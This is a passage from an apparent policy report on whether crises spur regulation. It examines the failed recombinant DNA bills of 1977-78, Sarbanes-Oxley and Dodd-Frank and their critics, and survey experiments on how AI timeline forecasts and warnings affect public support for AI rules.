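| S. 1217, April 1977 | Kennedy | The administration's proposal, which Kennedy rewrote around a federal licensing commission | Kennedy withdrew his support in autumn 1977 |
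| H.R. 7897, 1977 | Representative Paul Rogers | Federal inspection and enforcement, with limits on stricter local rules | No floor vote |
| Interim bill, 1978 | Representatives Harley Staggers and Rogers | NIH containment rules for everyone for two years, with $5,000 civil penalties | Approved in committee, no law |

Counts of the bills range from 12 to 16, depending on the period and whether near-copies are included. More than 100 witnesses testified before four subcommittees. None of the bills introduced in 1977 reached the floor of either chamber, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

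### Why no statute passed

Scientists fought the bills of 1977. That February, NIH invited leading researchers to read the proposed penalties, and Fredrickson recalled that their indifference soon disappeared. Scientists and their organisations then appealed strongly to Congress, and by Fredrickson's account legislators' enthusiasm for a law cooled steadily through 1977 and 1978. When Kennedy gave up on his bill in the autumn of 1977, *Gene Envy* (1977), a Harvard Crimson article hostile to the researchers, attributed his decision to their campaign. As late as January 1979, Berg wrote to a senator that he was "unalterably and unequivocally opposed" to federal, state or local legislation regulating the research.

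The most active university lobby in Washington wanted a federal law in 1978, so this opposition doesn't explain what happened that year. Harvard had resented the Cambridge moratorium and hoped Congress would override local rules. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. Staggers asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Congressional staff said the draft contained procedural errors, and Rogers produced another.

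New evidence probably helped the scientists' case more than their lobbying skill did. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease and other fields met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that adding foreign DNA to K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments, could not turn it into a dangerous germ. Walter Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that bills were advancing just as several of the people who had first raised the alarm were becoming convinced that the work was safe. Their change of mind must have influenced legislators who had relied on their original warning.

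The timing limits how much the Falmouth workshop can explain, though, because a House committee approved the interim bill in March 1978, nine months after it. The lack of demonstrated harm also predated the workshop. Singer (1977) had said that January, in *Testimony/California State Legislature*, that nobody had shown the experiments could produce a hazardous organism. Legislators who wanted a law were prepared to act while the risk was still uncertain.

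The guidelines gave Congress a ready-made text, which in Kingdon's terms should have made a law easier to pass. Zimmerman, a House staff member who worked on the interim bill, insists in the memo *The Recombinant DNA Act* that nobody in the negotiations ever proposed different safety standards. But the guidelines also reduced what a law would add. Most of the research depended on federal grants, so a statute would mainly have added penalties and coverage of private companies, which did little of the work at the time. Few politicians would fight hard for that once the public had lost interest.

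Congress failed to settle the dispute over preemption, the overriding of local rules by federal law. Universities wanted one national standard, while environmental groups wanted towns to be free to set stricter rules. In March 1978 the House Commerce Committee approved a version that would, as *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research* quotes it, "bar states and localities from setting their own standards". Two weeks later a House science subcommittee approved another version that allowed state rules where they were "necessary" to protect health. Kennedy, who represented Cambridge in the Senate, defended the right of towns to be stricter. Senate aides told Chira that Kennedy's bill would probably fail without some federal override.

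Zimmerman offers a more mundane explanation for 1977, that many amendments about procedure slowed the bills until they stalled. He also blames scientists for misunderstanding administrative law, which is unsurprising because they had opposed his bills. His point about amendments is still persuasive, because the disputes were over details that a frightened Congress would probably have settled quickly. In 1938 the House and Senate resolved a fight over drug advertising within months of the elixir deaths. In 1978 there were no deaths to force a compromise, and the promised benefits were becoming real. That September Genentech announced that bacteria had made human insulin in the laboratory.

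The most likely explanation is that the scientists' campaign, backed by the Falmouth findings, stopped the stricter bills of 1977. The issue of preemption then stalled the milder bill of 1978, and the guidelines made it easy for everyone to stop pursuing a statute.

### Was self-regulation enough?

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the NIH advisory committee, makes the case for self-regulation in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. The committee met in public, nobody was hurt, and researchers complied because they could lose their grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in 1980 without authorisation, Fredrickson cut his funding. On this view, a law would have added bureaucracy and been harder to correct once the danger proved smaller than expected.

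Critics thought the arrangement let scientists escape outside control. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH would be regulating research it paid for, and Jonathan King of MIT complained that the restrictions could only go "down". Some of the record supports them. Fear of outside rules influenced the final evening at Asilomar and Fredrickson's decision to issue the guidelines early. Enforcement also depended on people reporting breaches. At Harvard, an alleged violation came to light only after a local resident complained to NIH. Investigators later found that the scientist had essentially followed the guidelines but lacked NIH approval for his experiments.

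People who want to avoid legislation can still write serious safety rules, and the early guidelines were strict enough to anger many of the scientists who had asked for them. But the good safety record is weaker evidence than Walters suggests, because if the experiments were harmless, they would have been harmless under a statute or under no rules at all. It is unclear whether the guidelines replaced a law or made one unnecessary, and the same is true of the voluntary AI accord of September 2026.

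The guidelines' clearest weakness was that they did not bind companies working with their own money. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says federal agencies used existing powers to compel private laboratories to comply, but Talbot, writing as an NIH official in 1983, describes a voluntary scheme that began in January 1980. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees. The industry wanted public trust and cooperated reasonably well, but NIH could not have made a reluctant company join.

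### Looser federal guidelines, lasting local rules

Fredrickson's guidelines contained no procedure for revising them, and they hardly changed for two and a half years while the science advanced. He later regretted this, and he also regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted more experts on infection. A revision took effect on 2 January 1979. It exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others and set up a process for further changes, which then followed roughly every three months. NIH also enlarged its advisory committee from a small, mostly scientific group to 25 members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment or similar subjects. By about 1982 little oversight remained, and local institutions handled most of it. Walters estimates that the whole episode delayed research by two or three years at most.

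Cambridge accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and nobody seems to have noticed until the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory there in 1980. Biogen wanted the rules back because its executives had found towns without an ordinance unpredictable, whereas in Cambridge the argument had already taken place. The company helped the city write a new version, passed in April 1981, which covered large-scale production and required companies to pay for compliance. Biogen got annual inspections instead of the yearly permit reviews it had feared. A critic could call this regulatory capture, although the company also accepted health monitoring and sterilisation of its waste. Scheffler counts ninety communities with such regulations by 2024 around Boston, which became the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research.

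Urgency put a forecast harm on the agenda without a disaster, largely because the warning came from the experts who stood to lose from it. The scientists' alarm of 1974 and 1975 produced little in Congress beyond a proposed commission. The surge of bills came after the guidelines and the fight in Cambridge, when legislators had a text they could use and people living near the laboratories were angry.

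Congress did not pass a binding statute. NIH could enforce its guidelines against the people it funded, but only state and local rules bound everyone in their jurisdictions. The Cambridge ordinance was a good rule, considering that laypeople designed it in a few months under political pressure. It adopted the experts' technical standards and covered the companies that the experts had left out. The federal guidelines were technically detailed but hard to correct, and they would have given little protection if the danger had been real and a private company had ignored them.

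## Sarbanes–Oxley and Dodd–Frank: are laws made in a crisis worse?

Congress worked on recombinant DNA for about two years and passed nothing. In the summer of 2002, after a second large company turned out to have reported false profits, Congress took up a stalled bill on company accounts and passed it as the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in five weeks. Critics of crisis legislation often cite this law and the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which followed a worldwide banking crisis. They call such laws hasty, badly designed or captured by industry. A law can have one of these faults without the others, so each charge needs its own evidence.

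### From Enron to Sarbanes–Oxley

Enron, an energy trading company, admitted in the autumn of 2001 that it had overstated its profits, and went bankrupt in December. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Romano (2005) describes Congress's response in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*. On 24 April 2002, the Republican-controlled House passed a fairly mild bill by 334 to 90 after a single day of debate. In the Senate, the Democrat Paul Sarbanes took until the end of May to write a bill that the Democrats on his committee would accept. He then spent about a month winning over Michael Enzi, a Republican and the Senate's only certified public accountant.

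By June interest was fading. The Senate majority leader, Tom Daschle, could hope at best for a vote after the August recess, and opponents thought the pressure created by Enron had passed. On 26 June, news broke that WorldCom, a telephone company, had falsified its accounts too. The Senate took up the bill on 8 July and soon voted to limit debate and amendments. Share prices were falling steeply, and congressional elections were due in November. When negotiators from the two houses met, the Republicans accepted the Senate bill almost unchanged. On 25 July the House approved the final bill by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July.

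The Enron scandal put company accounts on the agenda and got a bill through one chamber. It took a second scandal, at WorldCom, to pass the stronger Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and a proposal was already finished when that scandal broke. Jon Corzine, a member of Sarbanes's committee, said the bill would have lost momentum without WorldCom and the other scandals that followed Enron, which is unusually direct evidence that alarm can get a law passed.

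### From the crash to Dodd–Frank

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and lending between banks froze. Congress first voted money to rescue the financial system. President Barack Obama proposed permanent rules in June 2009. The House passed a version that December by 223 votes to 202, and the Senate passed its own in May 2010 by 59 to 39. The House then passed the final bill by 237 to 192, and the Senate by 60 to 39. Obama signed the Dodd–Frank Act on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's failure.

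Dodd–Frank set up a council of regulators to watch for threats to the whole financial system. It also gave the government power to wind up large failing firms, created a consumer protection agency, and regulated much of the trade in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset. Alarm again led to a binding law, but this one took nearly two years to draft, so it is much harder to criticize as rushed than Sarbanes–Oxley. Most Republicans voted against it despite the crisis.

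### Four provisions and the research behind them

Romano concentrated on four provisions of Sarbanes–Oxley that regulated how companies run themselves, traditionally a matter for state law. She reviewed the existing studies of each practice to see whether they gave any reason to expect the provisions to benefit investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, had already pursued some of the same ideas.

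| Provision | What the studies found | How it entered the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Only independent directors may sit on the board committee that oversees the audit | 10 of 16 found no benefit from complete independence, and one gave inconsistent results | Senate committee's bill, with little discussion |
| Auditors may not sell certain other services to companies they audit | 19 of 25 gave no support for a ban, and three of these found better audits | Revival of a proposal that the SEC had only partly achieved in 2000 |
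| Companies may not lend money to their executives | The only study found that most loans helped executives buy shares, slightly raising their holdings | Amendment on the Senate floor, without debate |
| Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify financial reports and take responsibility for internal controls | Two studies of share prices, with conflicting results | Senate bill, after President Bush and the SEC had proposed versions |

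The ban on other services came from Arthur Levitt, who had chaired the SEC under President Clinton. When he sought a ban in 2000, the accounting profession's allies in Congress resisted and he had to compromise. His agency had answered complaints about missing evidence by saying that studies "cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear". After Enron, Levitt and his former chief accountant, Lynn Turner, advised the Democrats who wrote the bill. Three witnesses at the hearings mentioned research that contradicted the case for the ban, but no legislator followed up.

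The ban on loans to company officers is the best evidence of haste. Sarbanes's committee had decided only to make companies disclose such loans, because some witnesses had said they were occasionally useful. On 9 July Bush urged company boards to stop making them in a speech on Wall Street. Three days later Senator Charles Schumer proposed a complete ban, and the Senate agreed to it at once.

This is a strong criticism of how Congress made the decision but a weaker one of the Act, because the four provisions don't include its main innovation, a new regulator for auditors called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. They also don't include the new disclosure rules for off-balance-sheet transactions, which Enron had used to hide debt. Most of the studies compared companies that had chosen their own practices, and Romano acknowledges that such comparisons cannot prove cause and effect.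 Much of the research also appeared too late for Congress to use, although she thinks enough existed to justify caution.

Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the Act was unevenly drafted and skipped the usual vetting, but he attributes the ferocity of the attacks to its rejection of a popular academic theory that corporate law keeps improving without federal help. Romano holds a view of this kind. She argues that states compete to attract companies and so have good reason to get their rules right, and she wants the four provisions made optional or returned to the states. Speed does not seem to be her only objection, because she thinks the benefits of the 1930s securities laws have probably not been worth the cost, even though Congress passed those laws after years of hearings and a change of government.

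### An expiry date as the remedy

Romano thinks that waiting for calm before legislating would be too risky for any politician facing an election, so she wants every emergency law on financial markets to include a sunset clause, under which it lapses unless Congress renews it. In one version of her proposal, the SEC would review the law after three or four years, collect the relevant academic research and recommend whether to keep it. Because an agency seldom recommends giving up its own powers, she also suggests an outside committee of academics, investors and industry representatives. Congress had already done something similar with the federal regulator of commodity futures, which it created as a temporary agency that it had to reauthorise periodically.

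Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) extended the argument to Dodd–Frank. She contends that legislators in a crisis know too little about its causes, so they adopt existing proposals that were designed for other problems. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* adds that the American system of checks and balances makes the resulting mistakes very hard to undo, so regulation grows after each crisis and seldom shrinks. Her examples include the decades Congress took to repeal the 1933 separation of commercial from investment banking. Besides expiry dates, she wants regulators to have broad powers to grant exemptions and test rules on a small scale.

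The legal scholar John Coffee accepts that reform follows crashes but draws the opposite lesson. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) describes investors as a "latent group", many scattered people who are hard to organise. Banks and brokers are few, well funded and always represented in Washington. A crash briefly lets politicians mobilise investors against them. Once the alarm passes, the industry regains its advantage and works to weaken the law, so regulation tightens and loosens in what Coffee calls a regulatory sine curve.

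On this account a sunset clause helps the industry, because the vote on renewal comes after investors have stopped paying attention. The clause also means that deadlock helps the law's opponents instead of its supporters. Opponents need a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature to repeal a permanent law, but they only need to block renewal of one that expires. Legislators drafting AI laws must also decide whether to include an expiry date.

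A mandatory review that leaves the law in force would address most of Romano's concern about learning without giving opponents this advantage. It would not fully satisfy her, because she doubts that Congress corrects financial laws promptly even when people agree they are flawed. The history of Sarbanes–Oxley after it was passed is a test of that doubt.

### What Sarbanes–Oxley cost and what it achieved

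The most disputed provision was section 404, which made companies pay their auditors to check and report on internal controls, the procedures that guard against error and theft. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act. In one survey, section 404 cost America's thousand largest companies an average of $5.9 million each in the first year. Costs fell by 15 to 40 per cent in the second year, partly because companies and auditors learned what to do. They fell by about another quarter after the new accounting regulator simplified the checks in 2007. By 2012 companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for the auditor's check.

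Small companies paid more in proportion to their size. The economist Peter Iliev measured the cost by comparing companies just above and just below the $75 million line at which section 404 began to apply. In 2004 the rule raised audit fees by 86 per cent, or about $528,000 for the average company in his sample. Companies just above the line also reported their profits more cautiously. Because companies on either side of the line were otherwise similar, this is some of the best evidence that the rule caused both the cost and the benefit, though it is weak evidence about large companies.

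There is less evidence for some of the other harms that critics predicted. Fewer small companies went public, but the decline began in 2001, before the Act, and did not reverse after Congress exempted the smallest companies. More companies withdrew from the stock market after the Act, but the median one was worth only $23 million and would never have had to comply with section 404.

Accounting seems to have improved. Corrections of published accounts rose sharply after the Act and then fell just as sharply. The share of company frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Companies' opinions were mixed. In a large SEC survey of 2008–2009, only 19 per cent thought section 404 had brought them a net benefit in the year just completed, and 20 per cent thought costs and benefits were equal. A government survey in 2013 found that 80 per cent thought the auditor's check had improved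 their controls, but only 30 per cent thought it had raised investors' confidence in their company.

Coates and Srinivasan conclude that nobody can yet say whether the Act did more good than harm. It applied to almost all large public companies at once, leaving researchers no comparable group to measure it against, and stock exchanges changed their own rules at about the same time. So Romano's charge of poor design remains unproved for the Act as a whole, although their review offers no defense of the ban on loans, which they call "relatively toothless".

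The review also explains why the Act stayed unpopular with politicians. Audit fees are easy to add up, but the value of preventing fraud is extremely difficult to estimate. This is a further problem for sunset clauses, because lawmakers reassessing a law after a few years would have good figures for its costs and poor ones for its benefits.

The Act was easier to adjust than the theory of ever-growing regulation implies. Regulators loosened section 404 in 2007, and in 2012 Congress let most newly listed companies postpone the auditor's check for up to five years. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from the check, as Romano points out, but the SEC kept postponing it for them until the exemption became permanent in 2010, so they were not paying for it in the meantime. The Act had allowed for such changes by leaving the details to the accounting regulator.

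### Capture before the vote and after it

Regulatory capture can happen while a legislature drafts a law, or later, when agencies write the detailed rules and the industry asks for relief. More deliberation might help if an industry is writing its own exemptions into a hurried bill, but if the industry weakens a good law after the public has stopped paying attention, deliberating longer would only let it start weakening the law sooner.

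Sarbanes–Oxley shows little capture at the drafting stage. Sarbanes's committee held ten hearings and heard five witnesses for the accounting industry but none from the business community. According to a trade newspaper that Romano quotes, accountants' lobbying "effectively stopped the day WorldCom hit". The Business Roundtable, which represents large corporations, supported the Senate bill, while the Chamber of Commerce, most of whose members are small firms, opposed it. The accountants did get permission for up to two of them to sit on the new regulator's board, and Sarbanes dropped a plan to make companies count stock options as an expense. Still, alarm weakened the industry while the bill was being drafted, as Coffee's account would predict.

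Dodd–Frank took longer to pass than Sarbanes–Oxley, which gave lobbyists more time. Car dealers won an exemption from the new consumer agency even though many arrange loans, and banks kept the right to put a small share of their capital into hedge funds and private equity funds. These exemptions came out of long bargaining, so they are poor evidence that haste makes laws worse.

Most of the contest over Dodd–Frank took place after Obama had signed it. The Act ordered agencies to write about 400 rules and carry out 87 studies, and by its first anniversary they had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that Congress delegated so much to take credit for acting while leaving the agencies to take the blame for any failure. The delays gave the industry years to argue over each rule, though they don't show capture by themselves, because no set of agencies could have written so many rules on time.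 In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that would have helped shareholders nominate directors, because the agency had not properly analysed the rule's costs and benefits. The plaintiff was the Business Roundtable, which had supported the stricter accounting bill in 2002 at the height of the scandals.

Congress weakened Dodd–Frank in May 2018. The original Act had placed banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. The new law raised that threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply some stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. The Federal Reserve loosened those rules in 2019. Greg Becker, the head of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. The 2018 law passed the Senate by 67 votes to 31 with support from both parties, and many of its backers said they wanted to help smaller banks.

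Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, and First Republic followed in May. Each had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, the range where the rules had become looser. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank blamed the bank's managers first, then supervisors who had noticed problems but not forced the bank to fix them. It said the looser rules and a more lenient supervision policy had contributed to the supervisors' inaction.

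Experts still disagree about how much the rollback mattered. Silicon Valley Bank lost money because interest rates rose and its long-term bonds fell in value, while the official stress tests of those years mostly covered recessions with low rates. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the 2010 Act is named after, sat on Signature's board and denied that the change had caused its failure. The stricter rules might not have saved the banks, but they would probably have forced them to hold more cash and drawn attention to their weaknesses sooner.

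The episode supports Coffee's prediction that a crisis law loses strength once memories fade. Congress partly repealed Dodd–Frank eight years after passing it, even though the law had no expiry date to make repeal easier. Those who expect AI rules to weaken in the same way can point to the delays to the European Union's AI Act.

### How alarm spreads, and why countries respond differently

People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example. In a 1999 article, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this habit can start what they called an availability cascade. One person voices a fear, others treat it as information and repeat it, and the repetition makes the danger seem more likely. Some doubters keep quiet to avoid looking callous or ignorant. Campaigners and companies can set off a cascade deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein's best-known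 example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a buried chemical dump. Alarm there in the late 1970s helped produce the 1980 national law on cleaning up toxic waste, although later studies did not clearly confirm the illnesses residents feared.

The American public had plenty of examples to recall in 2002. Romano cites a count that found 471 stories about corporate scandals on the main television networks' evening news between January and July, up from 52 in the same months of 2001. Senator Phil Gramm, the senior Republican on Sarbanes's committee, voted for the bill even though he thought it had serious flaws, which is consistent with pressure to keep quiet. But the fraud was real, and investors could see their losses. It is much harder to tell a cascade from a justified warning when the harm is only forecast.

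Kuran and Sunstein wanted expert review and cost-benefit analysis to slow such cascades, though they accepted that a cascade can also draw attention to a danger that people have wrongly ignored. Relying on expert review is difficult in finance because the experts often work for the industry or hope to, and most of them did not see the 2008 crisis coming.

*Policy Shock*, a 2017 comparative volume edited by Edward Balleisen and colleagues, examined how governments responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from minor adjustments to new agencies and laws. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors within about a decade, while France kept most of its electricity nuclear. Both governments were reacting to the same event, so the difference must come largely from conditions that existed before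 it, such as Germany's anti-nuclear movement and France's heavy dependence on its reactors. A claim that crises make bad laws therefore needs evidence from more than one country, and from crises that produced no law. Romano herself mentions one such crisis, the stock market crash of October 1987. It was then the largest one-day fall in the market's history, but Congress did not significantly increase regulation in response.

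### What to compare a crisis law with

A crisis law is more fairly compared with what would probably have happened without it, including any harm from having no rule during a delay. Critics usually compare it with the law that a patient and well-informed legislature would have written, but that was not a likely alternative in 2002. Without the Senate bill, the likeliest outcome was a longer delay or the milder House version.

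A fair comparison would also include laws passed in quiet times. In December 2000, when there was no financial crisis, Congress attached the Commodity Futures Modernization Act to a large spending bill. The act kept regulators from overseeing most privately traded derivatives, and in 2008 such contracts brought the insurer AIG close to collapse. Congress also rolled back parts of Dodd–Frank in 2018, another quiet period. These cases show that the absence of a crisis doesn't guarantee careful debate or prevent industry influence, though they don't show that laws passed in quiet times are generally worse.

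Researchers could then compare individual provisions, since a single statute often contains both old proposals and last-minute additions. In Sarbanes–Oxley, dozens of legislators discussed the new regulator for auditors, and two committees had worked on it. It has survived a Supreme Court challenge almost intact. The ban on loans to executives, which nobody discussed, has few defenders. Lack of time cannot fully explain the difference, since the hastily written new-drug section of 1938 worked well. It may matter more whether a rule addresses the failure that caused the alarm. The 1938 section did so directly, whereas a general loan ban would hardly have stopped Enron or WorldCom from misstating their profits.

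By that standard, Sarbanes–Oxley was a reasonable law with some careless parts, and at first it cost small companies too much. Dodd–Frank is harder to judge as a whole. *Dodd-Frank* (2013), in the *Chapman Law Review*, welcomed parts of it but found it "more of an intricate reaction to our last financial crisis" than a repair of basic flaws. The criticism is fair, though Congress had released the banks that failed in 2023 from the Act's strictest requirements.

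## Survey experiments on urgency and support for rules

In most of the cases so far, the public, legislators and campaigners reacted to the same news at about the same time, so it is hard to tell from history alone whether a nearer threat makes ordinary people demand regulation. Survey experiments test that link more directly by giving randomly chosen groups different accounts of a danger and comparing what each group wants the government to do.

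### One forecast with three dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment on AI in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another read 2030, and the third read 2060. A control group read no forecast date.

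Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including limits on automation, money for retraining, more funding for AI research, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). The design was based on construal level theory, a psychological theory that how far away an event seems affects how people judge its risk. If near dates cause alarm, the 2026 group should have been the most worried and the most supportive of government action.

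Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation, according to the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups and compared them with the control group, they found more concern about technological unemployment but no change in policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) calls the increase modest and reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than a forecast of disruption within two years.

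The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a question that splits the public evenly, comparing two such groups would miss a five-point difference more often than not. It would usually detect a difference of eight points or more, so a large shift in opinion is unlikely.

The experiment may not have tested perceived imminence. Participants who read a forecast expected automation slightly earlier, but their views on when job losses would occur did not change meaningfully. The result is therefore good evidence that announcing a short timeline does little to persuade people, but weaker evidence that believing in one would leave their political views unchanged. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found expert forecasts.

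The experiment was also about jobs rather than catastrophe. Retraining and a basic income compensate people for a technology without restraining it, and only the question about limits on automation was close to being about regulation. Each participant read one brief text, whereas a real alarm can dominate the news for weeks. The fieldwork took place more than two years before the AI security incidents of 2026, so people had little besides forecasts to judge the risks by.

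### Warnings that frighten people without changing their politics

Zhang got a similar result before ChatGPT existed. In three experiments, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), telling people about workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

But policy preferences can change. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 working-age British participants use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk themselves and liked the technology better, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Concern for society seems to have mattered more than fear for their own jobs. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a threat to jobs raised support for regulation among people who knew more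 about technology. A warning may therefore raise support among part of the public while hardly changing the average.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on the effects of warnings about human extinction. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

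The extinction headlines slightly raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

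Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, as critics of AI doom have often claimed. If it does, alarm about extinction could weaken support for rules on those existing harms. The evidence was mixed but gave the claim little support. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the second experiment about their support for AI governance, but the article concentrates on perceived risk. It provides evidence that a warning can cause some alarm, but does not establish what people then want from government.

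Climate campaigners have tried to convey urgency through their choice of words. In 2019 the Guardian announced that it would replace "climate change" with terms such as "climate emergency" and "climate crisis". Feldman and Hart tested all three terms in *Upping the ante?* (2021), with 2,333 participants according to the New Statesman (2021). Participants saw invented tweets that used one of the terms and described the effects of climate change, actions to address it, or both.

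The choice of term did not affect fear, hope, belief that collective action could work, support for climate policy or intended political action, the five outcomes listed in Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021). "Climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. Feldman told Grist, an environmental magazine, that the tweets may have been too short to have an effect, or people may have stopped noticing terms that had become common. Two earlier studies had found that "climate crisis" could backfire, one among American college students and the other among Taiwanese conservatives, but Feldman and Hart found neither effect.

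The story's subject mattered more than the term it used. News about the effects of climate change made people more afraid and less confident that action would help, which is some of the best evidence for the fatalism described earlier. News about action tended to make people hopeful. An AI warning that comes with a specific bill might therefore work better than one that only describes the danger, although a result about climate tweets may not carry over to AI.

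In *The political effects of emergency frames in sustainability*, Patterson, Wyborn and colleagues (2021) looked beyond the effects of emergency language on individual readers. They ran no experiment, but reviewed research from several social sciences and proposed five dimensions on which the effects vary. In Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies*, they accept that emergency language can help to hold political attention, but warn that it can also shut people out of decisions and encourage quick fixes in place of lasting change. This warning resembles Romano's complaint about financial laws, and it would apply even if emergency language had no effect on public opinion.

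### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Officials might respond differently from the public, and one survey happened to question them before and after a sudden change in AI, the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, then put the same questions to a new sample of 504 between May and June 2023.

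| Officials who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The overall rise is large and statistically significant. It appears larger among Republicans than among Democrats, but that difference could be due to chance.

Officials' answers about particular harms and policies did not change significantly. In 2023 they were no more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs or worsen surveillance, or to favour a tax on robots or any other specific measure listed. The increase therefore doesn't seem to come from a new belief that harm was more likely or closer. ChatGPT caused no harm on the scale of the elixir or thalidomide, but it made AI familiar, and officials may have come to see AI as a normal subject for government.

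Part of this contrast may come from the questionnaire. Every official answered the general question about regulation, but each saw only five of the fifteen specific policies, so each policy had about 170 answers per year. Samples of that size can easily miss a moderate change. Support for some policies was also already high. Over the two years combined, 80 per cent favoured stricter data privacy rules and 72 per cent favoured regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair.

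The survey also had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events that year, including the May 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Because the two samples contained different people, it cannot show that any individual official changed their mind. Still, an 18-point rise among officeholders is much larger than any shift that a paragraph of text produced among the public.

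### Broad support and low priority

AI regulation was already popular before the autumn of 2026. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Average support for regulation was well above the midpoint of the scale in all seven countries. Participants also chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in aims, in whether governments or companies would be in charge, and in whether the rules were national or international. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first.

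American polls show a similar pattern. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of 2,000 adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. The poll was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Participants read descriptions of the technology and the controversy over it before answering, and they could endorse several approaches at once. The three most popular approaches included both treating AI like medicines and treating it like software, which suggests that many people wanted some kind of control without preferring a particular law.

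People who see AI as dangerous tend to favour restrictions more. Bullock and colleagues found in American data from 2023 that these people were more supportive of slowing AI development and banning some systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who perceived more risk had a stronger preference for safety. Neither finding shows that frightening someone would change their view, because a person who already distrusts technology companies might both fear AI and want it regulated. Experiments are a better guide to the effect of warnings.

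Support is different from salience, the weight an issue has when people decide what matters most or how to vote. A voter can want strict AI rules and still vote for a candidate who opposes them but promises cheaper housing. If most supporters behave this way, a legislator loses few votes by ignoring them, while a company that would have to comply has a strong reason to lobby.

Around May 2026, Free Systems' newsletter essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* noted that AI had not reached the top 20 issues for Americans. AI had, however, been the fastest-rising issue in a survey that January by the polling firm Blue Rose. By autumn there were more signs of concern. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) reported that the share of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete had risen seven points in a year, to 27 per cent. PBS News' *The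 one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported growing concern about AI's effect on the environment.

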